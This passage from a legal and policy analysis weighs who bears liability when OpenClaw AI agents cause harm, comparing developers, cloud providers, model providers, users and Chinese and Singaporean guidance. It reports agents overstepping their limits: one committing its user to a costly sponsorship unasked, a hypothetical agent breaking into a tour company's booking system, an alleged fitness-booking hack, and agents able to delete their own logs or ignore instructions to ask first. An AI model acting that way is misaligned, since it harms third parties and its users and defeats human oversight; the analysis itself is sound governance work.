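Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

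Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. An AI agent can't pay compensation, so Yao would shift liability to whoever gave it broad powers without a spending limit or a confirmation step.

To decide which row of the table applies, Yao would have a court read the agent's log and ask four questions. For case B, the answers would be roughly as follows:

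- **Did a person set a goal?** Yes, to book a boat trip.
- **Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harm?** Yes. The agent broke in to get the places.
- **Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?** Only in a technical sense. The agent could run the commands, but nobody had authorised a break-in.
- **Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?** Yes, because it entered a stranger's system.

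Case B belongs in the second row because the user set a harmless goal and the agent chose how to pursue it. This suggests that the developer or deployer is responsible.

This helps the user, but the tour company can't tell from it whom to sue. Yao often writes "developer or deployer", but with OpenClaw these are different parties with different defences.

Yao says that users who deliberately let an agent work unsupervised should bear more of the blame if they understood and accepted the specific risk. But OpenClaw works without approval prompts by default, so a user who merely started it hasn't made that choice. Yao adds that a single permissions prompt at set-up is of little use for an agent that keeps acting over time, and cites OpenClaw as an example.

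OpenClaw's record-keeping could be a problem too. Yao would require logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and would treat missing logs as a sign of defective design. OpenClaw stores transcripts as ordinary files on the machine it runs on, so an agent that can run any command there could presumably delete them.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also want courts to treat the system's behaviour and safeguards as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. This would count in the developers' favour in case A, because they had shipped a safe default, and against them in case B, because the confirmation step was missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more doubtful that liability law can settle such cases, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and so many parties share responsibility.

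### Free code and the MIT licence

OpenClaw's developers publish it under the MIT licence, a very common open-source licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The software comes "as is", "without warranty of any kind", so the developers do not promise that it works or is safe. The licence also excludes their liability for any claim, including one for negligence.

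Like the cloud contracts, the licence doesn't bind the tour company. The consumer in case A received the code inside an image and may never have seen the licence. Its disclaimer works best against the cloud provider, which knowingly took the code and built a product on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between an upstream and a downstream developer can affect which of them bears the risk of liability. A provider that simply downloads OpenClaw has no agreement with its developers except the licence, which leaves the risk with the provider.

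Many developers choose such licences for this reason. In *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), an interview study of people who publish AI models, one developer wanted an MIT-style licence so that the owner would take no responsibility for what others did. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into the documentation of every model it released. Users learn very little about the actual dangers from a disclaimer that developers copy without thinking.

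The developers have better defences than the wording of the licence. They earn nothing when a cloud company rents out a server with OpenClaw on it, and they can't refuse a customer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of attacks on OpenClaw agents, mentions a legal doctrine under which courts can take away profits that a company made unjustly at others' expense, but people who give software away have little profit to take. Mukherjee and Chang also note that a leading restatement of American product liability law covers commercial sellers, which is a poor fit for a free download.

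Liability at this scale could also ruin the developers. OpenClaw reports 4.5 million new agents a week. If only one in a million of them caused a loss like the tour company's 100,000, the developers would owe 450,000 for each week's new agents, with no sales revenue to pay it. They might stop publishing. Existing copies would stay in use, because the licence lets people keep them, but nobody would fix them at the source. Some legal systems exempt free software from product liability when its developers supply it outside a business.

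The argument that developers should not be held responsible because they are volunteers was more convincing in January 2026 than it is now. Steinberger says most maintainers still have day jobs, but the OpenClaw Foundation has large donors and has hired ten people, six of them engineers. It would be harsh to make a volunteer pay for an accident because they contributed a few lines of code. It seems reasonable to expect more of an organisation that has paid staff and decides what goes into each release, including quick fixes for serious flaws and an explanation of its default settings.

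### Warnings for people who use a command line

OpenClaw's developers have been fairly frank about its limits. Shadow, one of the maintainers, wrote on Discord that it is "far too dangerous" for people to use safely if they can't understand how to run a command line. The earlier version of OpenClaw's security guide describes it as both a product and an experiment, and states that no set-up is perfectly secure. Steinberger writes that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default.

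Steinberger is less convincing about *Agents of Chaos*. By his account, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and wrote up the failures as if ordinary users would encounter them. He objects that the researchers ran the agents in sudo mode (with an administrator's powers), disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox. The first two objections are fair, but OpenClaw gives agents broad command-line access and no sandbox by default.

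Installing OpenClaw at first took some technical skill, which kept out many of the people Shadow was worried about. One-click deployment removed that obstacle. Tencent Cloud also extended its free installation sessions to 17 Chinese cities, according to TechNode (2026), a news site that covers Chinese technology. Someone who had a Tencent engineer install their agent has no reason to read a maintainer's post on Discord.

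The developers could reply that they warned the cloud companies, which employ plenty of experts. American law accepts a similar argument for prescription drugs. As Yao explains, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient. But a doctor examines the patient and can refuse to prescribe the drug. A cloud company that sells the agent to anyone with a payment card does nothing comparable. The warning may help the developers in a dispute with the cloud company, which understood it. It is a poor defence against a beginner who never saw it, and no defence against the tour company, which could not have protected itself by reading it.

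The developers also knew that beginners were coming and welcomed them. Vonng's *Tencent Cloud 'Reduced' the Lobster King's Load by 180 GB* reproduces a post in which Baidu celebrated installing OpenClaw for nearly 1,000 visitors and opening it to its app's roughly 700 million monthly users. Steinberger replied, "Amazing. We're open for maintainers or sponsorships :)". The foundation now says its mission is to bring personal AI to everyone, and it is proud that many users had never written code before. An organisation that recruits such users can't rely on a warning to stay away.

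### Skill authors and Tencent's copy of ClawHub

Skill authors have a separate responsibility. Someone who publishes a skill that steals passwords is the main wrongdoer but is likely to be anonymous. An author who makes an honest mistake is in much the same position as a volunteer who contributes to OpenClaw. The security guide tells users to treat skill folders as trusted code, which in practice leaves them to judge a stranger's work.

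OpenClaw's developers have more control over skills than over the cloud companies' images, because they run ClawHub and can remove skills from it. In one month in spring 2026, Steinberger's team closed more than 700 moderation cases. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. Stricter scanning would presumably catch more malicious skills, but it would also block more harmless ones.

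This control ends when someone copies the store. On 11 March, Tencent launched SkillHub with more than 13,000 skills from ClawHub, according to Vonng, who is openly hostile to Tencent. Caixin (2026) quotes Steinberger's complaint from the next day that "they copy yet they don't support the project in any way". He said people had emailed him to complain that his download limits slowed their copying, and he asked Tencent to help rather than push his server costs into five figures.

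Tencent replied that SkillHub was a local mirror for Chinese users and credited ClawHub as its source. It said SkillHub had served users 180 gigabytes in 870,000 downloads in the first week, while taking only about 1 gigabyte from ClawHub. TechNode (2026) describes ClawHub as MIT-licensed, so Tencent probably needed no permission. Steinberger later said he objected to the lack of contact beforehand, not to mirrors in principle.

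Tencent offered its figures to show that it had reduced the load on Steinberger's servers, but they also show how much of the distribution he no longer controlled. If the developers delete a malicious skill from ClawHub, the copy on SkillHub stays available until Tencent removes it too. Only Tencent could have withdrawn a dangerous skill or warned the people who had installed it through those 870,000 downloads.

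### The foundation, its sponsors and the model providers

The foundation is the obvious defendant for recent versions of OpenClaw, though Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI. The first cloud images contained versions released before the foundation existed, so a claimant harmed by one of those might have to sue Steinberger personally.

Giving money to the project shouldn't make a sponsor liable, since a donor doesn't choose the default settings. But some sponsors do much more. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to OpenClaw's security and to ClawHub, and its internal security team shares information about vulnerabilities directly with the project. As a cloud provider, Tencent would struggle to argue that it didn't know about a flaw its own staff were helping to fix. OpenAI is a major donor and also sells models that OpenClaw can use.

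Model providers have control that OpenClaw's developers lack. A provider that runs the model on its own servers receives every request and sends back every step, including those of the break-in in case B, while OpenClaw's developers can't see what the agent is doing on a rented server. The provider could train the model to refuse such requests, or watch for signs of an attack, but it may not be able to tell an attack from a security test that the system's owner has approved.

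Courts have not yet settled how far this responsibility goes. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. In the lawsuit, which is over the attack on Hugging Face, a nonprofit argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Even if the nonprofit wins, the result may not apply to case B, where the model provider trained the model but somebody else built and started the agent.

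If the user runs a downloaded model on their own server, the company that trained it can't see or stop any of the requests, so the choice of model matters even more. OpenClaw's security guide recommends modern models that better resist manipulation for any agent that has tools. A beginner is likely to keep whichever model the cloud provider selected.

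## The case that the cloud provider is responsible

A cloud provider chooses the default model, among other things, for everyone who starts its image. Three arguments support making the provider pay when a server started from that image causes harm. The provider can prevent some harms more cheaply than anyone else, it makes money by spreading the risk, and it may be the only party that a victim can find and collect from. These arguments depend on different facts, so a provider might rebut one and still lose on another.

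### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the prevention argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that he wanted to replace the search for fault with simpler strict-liability rules that make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. The no-fault essay makes a similar argument about incentives.

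Calabresi's first goal, as he recalls in *Neologisms Revisited* (2005), was to reduce the sum of accident costs and safety costs, not to prevent every accident. Spending 100 to avoid a loss of 10 would therefore be a mistake. He also wanted to distribute losses fairly, spread them across people and over time, and keep the system cheap to run.

Suppose 10,000 customers start an image with the open gateway of case A. The provider would spend 2,000 to close the gateway in the image and test the change. A customer acting alone would need an hour, worth 20, to learn what a gateway is and close it. If nobody acts, intruders get into one server in a hundred and cause a loss of 8,000 each time. With these invented figures, the totals are:

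| Who closes the gateway | Cost of prevention | Losses to intruders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Half the customers | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Every customer | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| The provider, before release | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

A single fix by the provider costs a hundredth of the 200,000 that 10,000 separate fixes would cost. It would remain the better choice unless its cost rose above that total.

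The provider's advantage shrinks once servers are running, because most images leave updates to the user. If the provider discovers the mistake after 6,000 customers have started the image, a corrected version protects only the 4,000 who haven't. The others would each have to spend an hour fixing it, and their time would be worth 120,000 in total. But the provider knows who they are and could email them a command to paste, which might cut the hour to six minutes and the total to 12,000.

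By the same reasoning, the user is sometimes responsible. Someone who has connected a bank account that the agent doesn't need can disconnect it in a minute. The provider would have to find out what each of its 10,000 customers was using the agent for before it could do this for them.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, applied similar reasoning to internet providers whose subscribers spread computer viruses. They argued that a provider could look for suspicious traffic, phone the subscriber, or slow a hijacked connection, and that liability would give it a reason to do so. A cloud provider has more control over its own software image than an internet provider had over a subscriber's computer, because it configured the image itself.

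Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents are so unpredictable that even their developers can't tell customers everything that might go wrong. This makes it harder for customers to protect themselves by choosing better products, so the law has more need to make suppliers compensate them. Herbosch therefore thinks strict liability is probably the best rule for very complex applications, such as self-driving cars. Cloud customers face a similar problem, since a beginner comparing two OpenClaw images has almost no way of telling which is safer.

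Calabresi's rule works less well when it's unclear who the cheapest avoider is. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* examines accidents that either of two parties could have prevented. If neither knows what prevention would cost the other, they can't predict whom a court will hold liable, and each may leave the precaution to the other. This is hardly a problem for the open gateway, because the provider's fix is so much cheaper.

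This problem is serious in case B, where the developers could have required confirmation, the model provider could have trained its model to refuse, and the tour company could have repaired its booking system. Calabresi's test applies to victims too. In an early article, he asked why people treat a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving rather than of walking.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest that when it is unclear who could avoid a harm most cheaply, the cost should go to whoever can most easily persuade or pay that party to act. The cloud provider is a plausible candidate, since it has a contract with the user, often selects the model and, in Tencent's case, employs people who work on OpenClaw. The tour company didn't know the agent existed. But a small cloud company has little influence over a large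 AI company, and the model provider is also well placed to bargain. The prevention argument is strong in case A and debatable in case B.

### Profit from spreading the risk

The second argument is that it is unfair for a company to profit from exposing strangers to a danger and leave the losses with whoever gets hurt. The argument applies even if the company could not have prevented the harm.

Lichtman and Posner describe an economic version of this argument. Even if a retailer can do nothing more to make its delivery drivers careful, requiring it to pay for their accidents still adds that cost to the price of a delivery, so customers order fewer.

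Cloud providers promoted OpenClaw to win business and have told investors about the results. DigitalOcean's chief executive said customers had created nearly 30,000 one-click OpenClaw servers within days of the launch, according to MarketBeat. At the original entry price of $24 a month, these servers would bring in about $720,000 a month if customers kept them all.

In Tencent's results for 2025, its chairman named QClaw and WorkBuddy, two of the company's products from the OpenClaw boom, among "encouraging early signs" that its investment in AI would pay off. Demand for AI services also helped Tencent's cloud revenue grow in the second quarter of 2026, though that covers much more than OpenClaw.

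The cloud provider doesn't always earn the money from model use. According to a Tencent Cloud source quoted in Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026), Tencent Cloud prepares the servers and tools, while model companies process the tokens, the small units of text by which they usually charge. Volcano Engine can earn from both, because its parent ByteDance makes the Doubao models. Caixin reported that those models were processing 120 trillion tokens a day in March, across all uses.

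A provider could also spread the losses among its customers. Suppose that each year one in 30,000 servers causes a loss of 100,000, like the tour company's. Split among 30,000 customers, that comes to 3.33 each per year, or about 0.28 a month. The customers who benefit from agents would then pay for the damage together, instead of leaving the tour company to bear it alone.

But profit alone is too broad a basis for responsibility. A company that rents out a bare server also profits when a customer installs OpenClaw on it. Gordon reports that freelance engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install the agent on-site, and that a district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies. The engineers profited and the district hoped to, but it would be strange to make either compensate the tour company.

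Lichtman and Posner hesitated to hold internet providers liable on this ground alone. New subscribers brought benefits to other people as well as dangers, so a rule that made providers pay for the harm but didn't reward them for the benefits could keep too many people offline. Agents may also bring both, and the same rule for cloud providers could keep too many people from using them.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, suggests a narrower rule. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior says the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share "when their choices contribute to harm". Lior was talking about models, but this condition also suits OpenClaw images well. It covers the provider that left the gateway open, but not one that merely rented out a bare server, and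 probably not the provider in case B, which configured the server carefully.

Lior adds that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine its software. A court could similarly infer fault from an image that leaves thousands of gateways open to the internet.

### A party the victim can find

When the tour company examines its records, it may find only the internet address of the server the attack came from. Anyone can look up which cloud provider owns the address, but only the provider knows who rented the server. Axios reports a similar case, in which an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class, taking another person's place. The person who lost the place would have struggled to find out whose agent it was.

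This problem is older than AI agents. Hamdani observed in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) that because internet users were relatively anonymous, victims were pursuing internet providers for what subscribers had done.

The cloud provider can also usually afford to pay for the harm. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* reports that Tencent's cloud unit made an adjusted operating profit of 5 billion yuan ($724.7 million) in 2025. The tour company's 100,000, even if it were in dollars, would be less than 0.014% of that profit.

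Holding someone who can pay liable also gives people more reason to be careful. Lichtman and Posner give the example of a retailer's delivery driver who has no money. If the law holds only the driver liable, the retailer can leave the risk with the driver, and victims can't collect more than the driver has. The retailer and driver then have too little reason to prevent accidents. A cloud contract that makes users responsible for damage they can't pay for has much the same effect.

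A company isn't responsible for harm just because it is rich and easy to find, or the electricity company that powers the data centre would be responsible too. Lichtman and Posner treat the difficulty of reaching the wrongdoer as a reason to consider holding someone else responsible, and then ask whether that party could have prevented the harm or should bear it as a cost of its business. And some sellers of OpenClaw images are small companies that couldn't pay much more than a user could.

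When the user is hard to find, a less drastic solution is to trace the agent to its owner through the account used to call the model, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes. This works because most agents use a model run by another company, which logs each request against an account. It doesn't work when the owner runs the model privately, but if the owner rents the server, the cloud provider's billing records could help.

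A court could order the provider to identify the customer without making the provider pay for the damage. The tour company would then know whom to sue, although the customer might have no money.

### What a provider can see

Before OpenClaw existed, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed another role for companies that rent out cloud computing power. Governments would use them as regulatory intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would protect AI models from theft, keep records of customers' computing use, verify who customers were and what they were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. They might, for example, disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

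This was a proposal for regulation, not for compensating victims. It covered only the most advanced AI systems, which a few large companies were building at enormous cost. Heim and colleagues deliberately excluded individuals and small businesses. They also excluded services that provide preconfigured AI models, though they thought the same roles could help if governments decided to regulate those services. President Trump has since revoked the executive order they used as their American case study.

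A cloud provider knows which customers started its OpenClaw image, because they selected it from a catalogue. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider can also identify customers from billing records, and can use data on hardware use to tell whether someone is training a large model or running one at scale. To learn much more, it would need access to the customer's code and data. Billing records and hardware data would reveal little about an OpenClaw server, which usually sends text to a model running elsewhere and may look much like a small website.

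*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems in use. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting these systems use technology already in commercial production, though the methods may not be ready to enforce rules. Ansari expects them to work when the company deploying the AI cooperates and the user has limited skill, and warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training does.

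Cloud providers can object that they have neither the right nor the practical means to watch everything their customers' agents do. Providers such as AWS make privacy promises, and data protection law restricts what a provider may do with personal information. Some providers may also be unable to see what an agent is doing. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes virtual servers whose hardware shields their memory from the cloud infrastructure, so that an agent's data stays private even if someone compromises that infrastructure.

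Lichtman and Posner are suspicious of companies that arrange to have no control, such as a taxi business that makes each cab a separate company to avoid liability for its drivers. Shielded memory has the better purpose of protecting customers. Lichtman and Posner also accept that some monitoring does too much harm. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by watching calling patterns more closely, but this would invade people's privacy and interfere with legitimate calls.

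The monitoring objection is a good reason not to make providers watch every agent, but it doesn't apply in case A. The provider assembled the image before the consumer had put anything on it, so it could have checked the gateway without reading anyone's files.

| | Duties over the image | Duties to watch agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider examines | Its own software and default settings | Customers' messages, files or network traffic |
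| When it does so | Before each release, and when someone reports a flaw | Continuously |
| What makes the cost grow | The number of releases | The number of agents |
| Case A | The provider finds the open gateway before release | The provider may notice the intruder only after the files are gone |
| Case B | Little help, because the image was sound | Doubtful, because the break-in may look like ordinary web requests |

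The provider's duty over an image can continue after the customer starts it. The provider can withdraw an old image, publish a working update and tell affected customers about a serious flaw without looking inside their servers. With a managed agent such as DuClaw, the duty would naturally extend to the running version.

Providers can also do limited monitoring without reading messages. Lichtman and Posner suggested that internet providers record the size, duration and timing of communications but not their content. A cloud provider could use such records to notice that a server had suddenly begun contacting thousands of strangers, which might expose an agent that criminals were using to send spam. The records probably wouldn't reveal a problem if an agent was making a few requests to a boat company's booking page.

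### Careless hosts and home computers

Another objection is that liability would lead careful providers to raise their prices or withdraw their images, and customers would then move to a careless foreign host or run the agent at home. Heim and colleagues worried that AI companies would move to countries with weaker oversight. Ansari makes a related point about downloadable models. People can run them outside the large cloud companies, so rules that apply only to those companies would not cover that use.

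The size of this effect depends on the duty. In the earlier example, checking the image cost 2,000 for 10,000 customers, or 0.20 each, and hardly anyone would change hosts over that. Continuous monitoring would cost far more, and liability for every harmful act by an agent might too. The figure of 0.28 a month was based on a known and very low accident rate, but a provider that can't estimate the rate or buy insurance may prefer to stop offering the image.

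Running an agent at home is also less attractive than the objection assumes. Global Voices described users who tried it and were frustrated. Those who succeed get the developers' default setting, a closed gateway, which is safer than the image in case A. But an agent on a family's main computer may be able to reach everything stored there.

Hamdani raised a related concern that liability might lead internet providers to exclude too many people, because providers don't receive the full value of what their subscribers do online. Lichtman and Posner replied that viruses also drive people offline, and less selectively, whereas a liable provider could charge risky subscribers more. If too many harmless people still left, the government could subsidise their access instead of exempting providers from liability. Similarly, cities enforce health codes on restaurants even though restaurants benefit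 neighbouring shops by bringing them customers.

This reply is weaker for OpenClaw. A cloud provider that respects its customers' privacy can't easily tell which ones are risky, so it may have to charge everyone more.

### Would providers offer less protection?

Liability could discourage providers from offering the safeguards they now add. If courts treat control as a reason for liability, AWS's sandbox and DigitalOcean's container become evidence that those companies shaped how the agent works. Their lawyers might advise them to sell a bare server with a link to installation instructions. Beginners would then lose protections they are unlikely to set up themselves.

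Lichtman and Posner's answer to the taxi companies applies here too. A court should ask what control the provider could reasonably have had, as well as what control it kept. Under that test, removing the sandbox should weaken the legal position of a company that sells one-click deployment to beginners. The company could sell only bare servers instead, but it would lose the customers who chose the image because they couldn't install OpenClaw themselves.

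The type of liability also matters. Under negligence, safeguards help a provider show that it took reasonable care. In Axios, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Under strict liability, even a careful provider would have to pay for harm when its safeguards failed, but it would still benefit from fewer failures.

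Liability might also make users careless, since someone who expects compensation has less reason to keep a backup. Lichtman and Posner note that courts already deal with this problem in road accidents by reducing what drivers owe to careless pedestrians. Herbosch would likewise stop people who deploy an AI from recovering compensation for harm caused by their own carelessness. In case A, the provider might therefore have to pay only part of the 8,000.

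Providers may also protect strangers without the threat of liability. A working paper announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) criticised Lichtman and Posner for ignoring the informal rules that internet providers already used to limit malware and punish those who spread it. Cloud companies could develop similar rules. But internet providers have some influence over a careless provider because they depend on one another to carry traffic. The tour company has no such influence over a cloud provider.

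### Power over open-source software

If cloud providers are responsible for the open-source software they offer, they will want to choose it themselves. A small provider may drop all but the most popular images, while a large one can afford to test many. The large provider might also use safety as an excuse to favour its own agent over an independent project. In China, Tencent and Alibaba have a head start because they can already connect agents to their own payment, messaging and shopping services, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*.

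Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a similar conflict over who should decide whether a person may use an AI agent to operate their account on an online platform, for instance to compare products and place orders. A platform that can refuse any agent can protect its security, but it can also block useful competitors, which discourages people from investing in agents. If users decide alone, other people may bear some of the risk.

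Zhang and Xu favour certification. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met requirements such as clear authorisation, records that others can audit, and limits on how often it makes requests. It could still refuse an agent that failed them. Their results come from an economic model and illustrative simulations, and concern access to accounts, not the hosting of software.

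A similar arrangement could work for OpenClaw images. A public standard might require a closed gateway, a supported version and an update method that beginners can use. An independent seller's image that met the standard would have the same access to the marketplace as the provider's own. Large companies might try to write the standard to suit themselves, and the cost of testing could exclude small projects. The company that sells an image could pay for its tests, so that volunteers could still publish their code as before.

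A duty over images would also leave customers free to install anything they liked on a bare server. A duty to watch every agent would limit that freedom, because providers would have to decide which unfamiliar programs were safe enough to run, and a new open-source project with no company behind it would be easy to refuse.

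## The case for dividing duties among all of them

People who favour dividing duties would give each party the tasks it can perform, so that no single party carries the whole burden. Their argument starts from the limits on what each party can do. A cloud provider can close the gateway in an image before anyone starts it, but it can't decide whether a customer's agent needs to see a tax return. OpenClaw's developers can repair the code, but they can't update a server that somebody else has rented.

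Before OpenClaw existed, the committee that leads China's work on AI safety standards, TC260, wrote in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) that developers, service providers and users must each assume their own responsibilities. A Chinese official discussing OpenClaw at a forum likewise called for coordinated action by AI providers, users and regulators, the South China Morning Post reported. At the same forum, Han Xinyi, who runs the payments company Ant Group, put the responsibility for security on AI developers.

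### The emergency centre's guidelines

On 10 March 2026, China's internet emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile". According to China Daily (2026), it also noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms were offering one-click deployment. Twelve days later, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published guidelines with separate recommendations for individual users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. MLex, a regulatory news service, saw the guidelines as a move beyond broad warnings towards more hands-on governance.

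In *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, Cui (2026) writes that individuals should run OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or an isolated container. They should keep it off their everyday work computers, run it without administrator privileges and give it no sensitive personal data. Cloud providers should assess and harden the servers they rent out, build in suitable security protections, and strengthen the security of their supply chain and data, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*.

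One-click deployment completes the individual's first task, because a rented server is separate from the family computer. The advice on personal data is harder to follow. An agent can't tidy an inbox without seeing private messages, and it couldn't have sorted the tax records in case A without reading them. The consumer in that case went against the advice, and the provider evidently didn't check its image properly. But the provider's mistake let the intruder in, while the consumer's choice affected only how much the intruder could destroy.

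Chinese officials and OpenClaw's developers also give different accounts of the default settings. Cui summarises an official warning that default configurations accept connections from any outside address and require no authentication. According to the developers' documentation, the gateway listens only at the machine's internal address. The officials may have been describing servers they found online, some of which could have been built from badly made images. The developers were at fault if the default was open, but if somebody opened it later, the fault lies with whoever packaged or configured that copy. Duties are hard to divide without a record of who chose each setting.

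### The AI Industry Alliance's guide

China's AI Industry Alliance, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟, published a much more detailed guide in April. Its main writers were a think tank under the industry ministry and seven companies. Three of the companies, Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, offer OpenClaw to their customers. The other four, including Zhipu and MiniMax, develop AI models. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI policy, writes in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the Alliance treats cloud providers as "the key governance lever" and is running security tests.

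The Alliance sorts everyone into users and providers. A user is a person or organisation that deploys, runs and uses an agent of the OpenClaw type. A provider is a company or organisation that supplies such an agent, or technical or hosting services for it. A cloud company that publishes an image is clearly a provider. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one too, though many of the provider's duties are written for a supplier that knows its customers.

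Companies that only supply the model have no list of duties of their own. Instead, the provider must check their credentials and the model's safety mechanisms, and must be able to switch back to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

Individual users bear "direct responsibility" for how they use the agent, for data security and for the consequences of its operations. Business users are responsible for the results and the potential risks. The main duties are as follows:

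| Stage | Subject | User | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Disclosure | Assess the risks of the planned use | Explain data handling, key settings, risks and each side's responsibilities in plain language |
| Deployment | Least privilege | Check that the agent has no more access than its task needs | Limit the networks, files and tools the agent can reach; leave high-risk tools off |
| Deployment | Human confirmation | Check that powerful operations need approval | Add approval steps for risky operations, such as rewriting data or running scripts |
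| Use | Least privilege | Review permissions every month or quarter | Provide monitoring and alerts |
| Use | Human confirmation | Approve deletions of important files, money transfers and the release of sensitive data | Already built in at deployment |
| Use | Vulnerabilities | Prepare a plan for stopping the agent in an emergency | Report flaws to the industry ministry's database, tell users and commit to repair deadlines |
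| Shutdown | Logs | Keep key logs for at least six months | Supply records for audits |
| Shutdown | Deletion | Export data, cancel keys and tokens, and test that they no longer work | Stop every process; delete servers, storage and backups |

Providers are responsible for 30 of the 52 items in the guide's checklist, so the guide does not seem to be an attempt by cloud companies to shift the blame, despite its sentence about individuals. At deployment, when someone must make sure the gateway is closed, providers have 16 items and users have eight. The companies also endorsed duties that their own contracts disclaim. Tencent Cloud's plugin agreement holds users responsible for configuration errors, but the guide the company helped write lists restricting network access and verifying who is connecting among providers' duties.

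The companies' interests are easier to see in the wording, under which providers should include isolation measures such as containers and sandboxes "according to actual needs". A duty this flexible is unlikely to burden the companies that helped draft it. Huawei Cloud, for example, runs the agent outside any container but could argue that its rented server provides enough isolation, since its *Preparations* describes the server as a virtual machine separate from the customer's other systems.

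Another weakness is that the guide gives retirees the same checklist as banks. If they followed it literally, the retirees who queued outside Tencent's headquarters would each have to appoint a security administrator, set alarm thresholds and decide how quickly to respond to each kind of incident. The Alliance tells everyone to choose the measures that suit their circumstances, so a beginner can skip most of the list, but the guide doesn't assign the skipped tasks to anyone else.

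TC260 published a practice guideline on agents on 1 July. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, the guideline is meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, run and retire agents securely.

### Singapore's advice to users

Singapore's authorities gave nearly all the work to whoever deploys the agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. The *Case Study* tells users to be prepared to add safeguards themselves because OpenClaw has few built-in security controls.

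The country's Cyber Security Agency published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) two weeks later. The advisory makes six recommendations to individuals and ten to organisations, which is more realistic than a single list for both. It makes none to cloud providers or developers. IMDA cites the Chinese guidelines, so it knew that other authorities had divided duties among more parties.

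A practical reason to address users first is that they can't wait for everyone else to make OpenClaw safe. IMDA notes that by late April a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in the software, including over 100 of high severity and over ten critical ones. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by mid-February.

Much of the advice is too technical for a beginner, however. IMDA recommends keeping the emergency stop, network restrictions and logging in a separate system that the agent can't change. The agent should work with placeholder passwords, which another program replaces with real ones as each request goes out. Approval steps should also be built into the system, because an agent may ignore or "forget" a written instruction to ask first. The logs need attention too, because by default OpenClaw saves them in a temporary folder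 that the computer empties whenever it restarts.

A cloud provider could build most of these protections into an image, so IMDA's list for users also largely describes what a careful provider could do for them.

IMDA says people should accept the risks of a more powerful agent only through "an intentional decision", not by overlooking the default settings. The consumer in case A never made such a decision. IMDA's warning about "unintended actions from creative problem-solving" nearly describes case B. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and a proxy program that checks all outgoing traffic and blocks services the agent has no permission to contact. But the proxy would have had to allow access to the tour company's booking page, because the user had asked for a booking.

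### When two parties have the same task

Sharing a task can make it less likely that anyone does it properly. The Alliance tells the provider to set the agent's network permissions and the user to check them. The user may catch a mistake the provider missed, but if each relies on the other to be careful, the mistake may go unnoticed.

Suppose a careful party catches 90% of open gateways. Two careful parties who check independently would miss only 1%. But if each makes less effort because the other is also checking, and catches only 50%, together they would miss 25%, more than the 10% a single careful party would miss.

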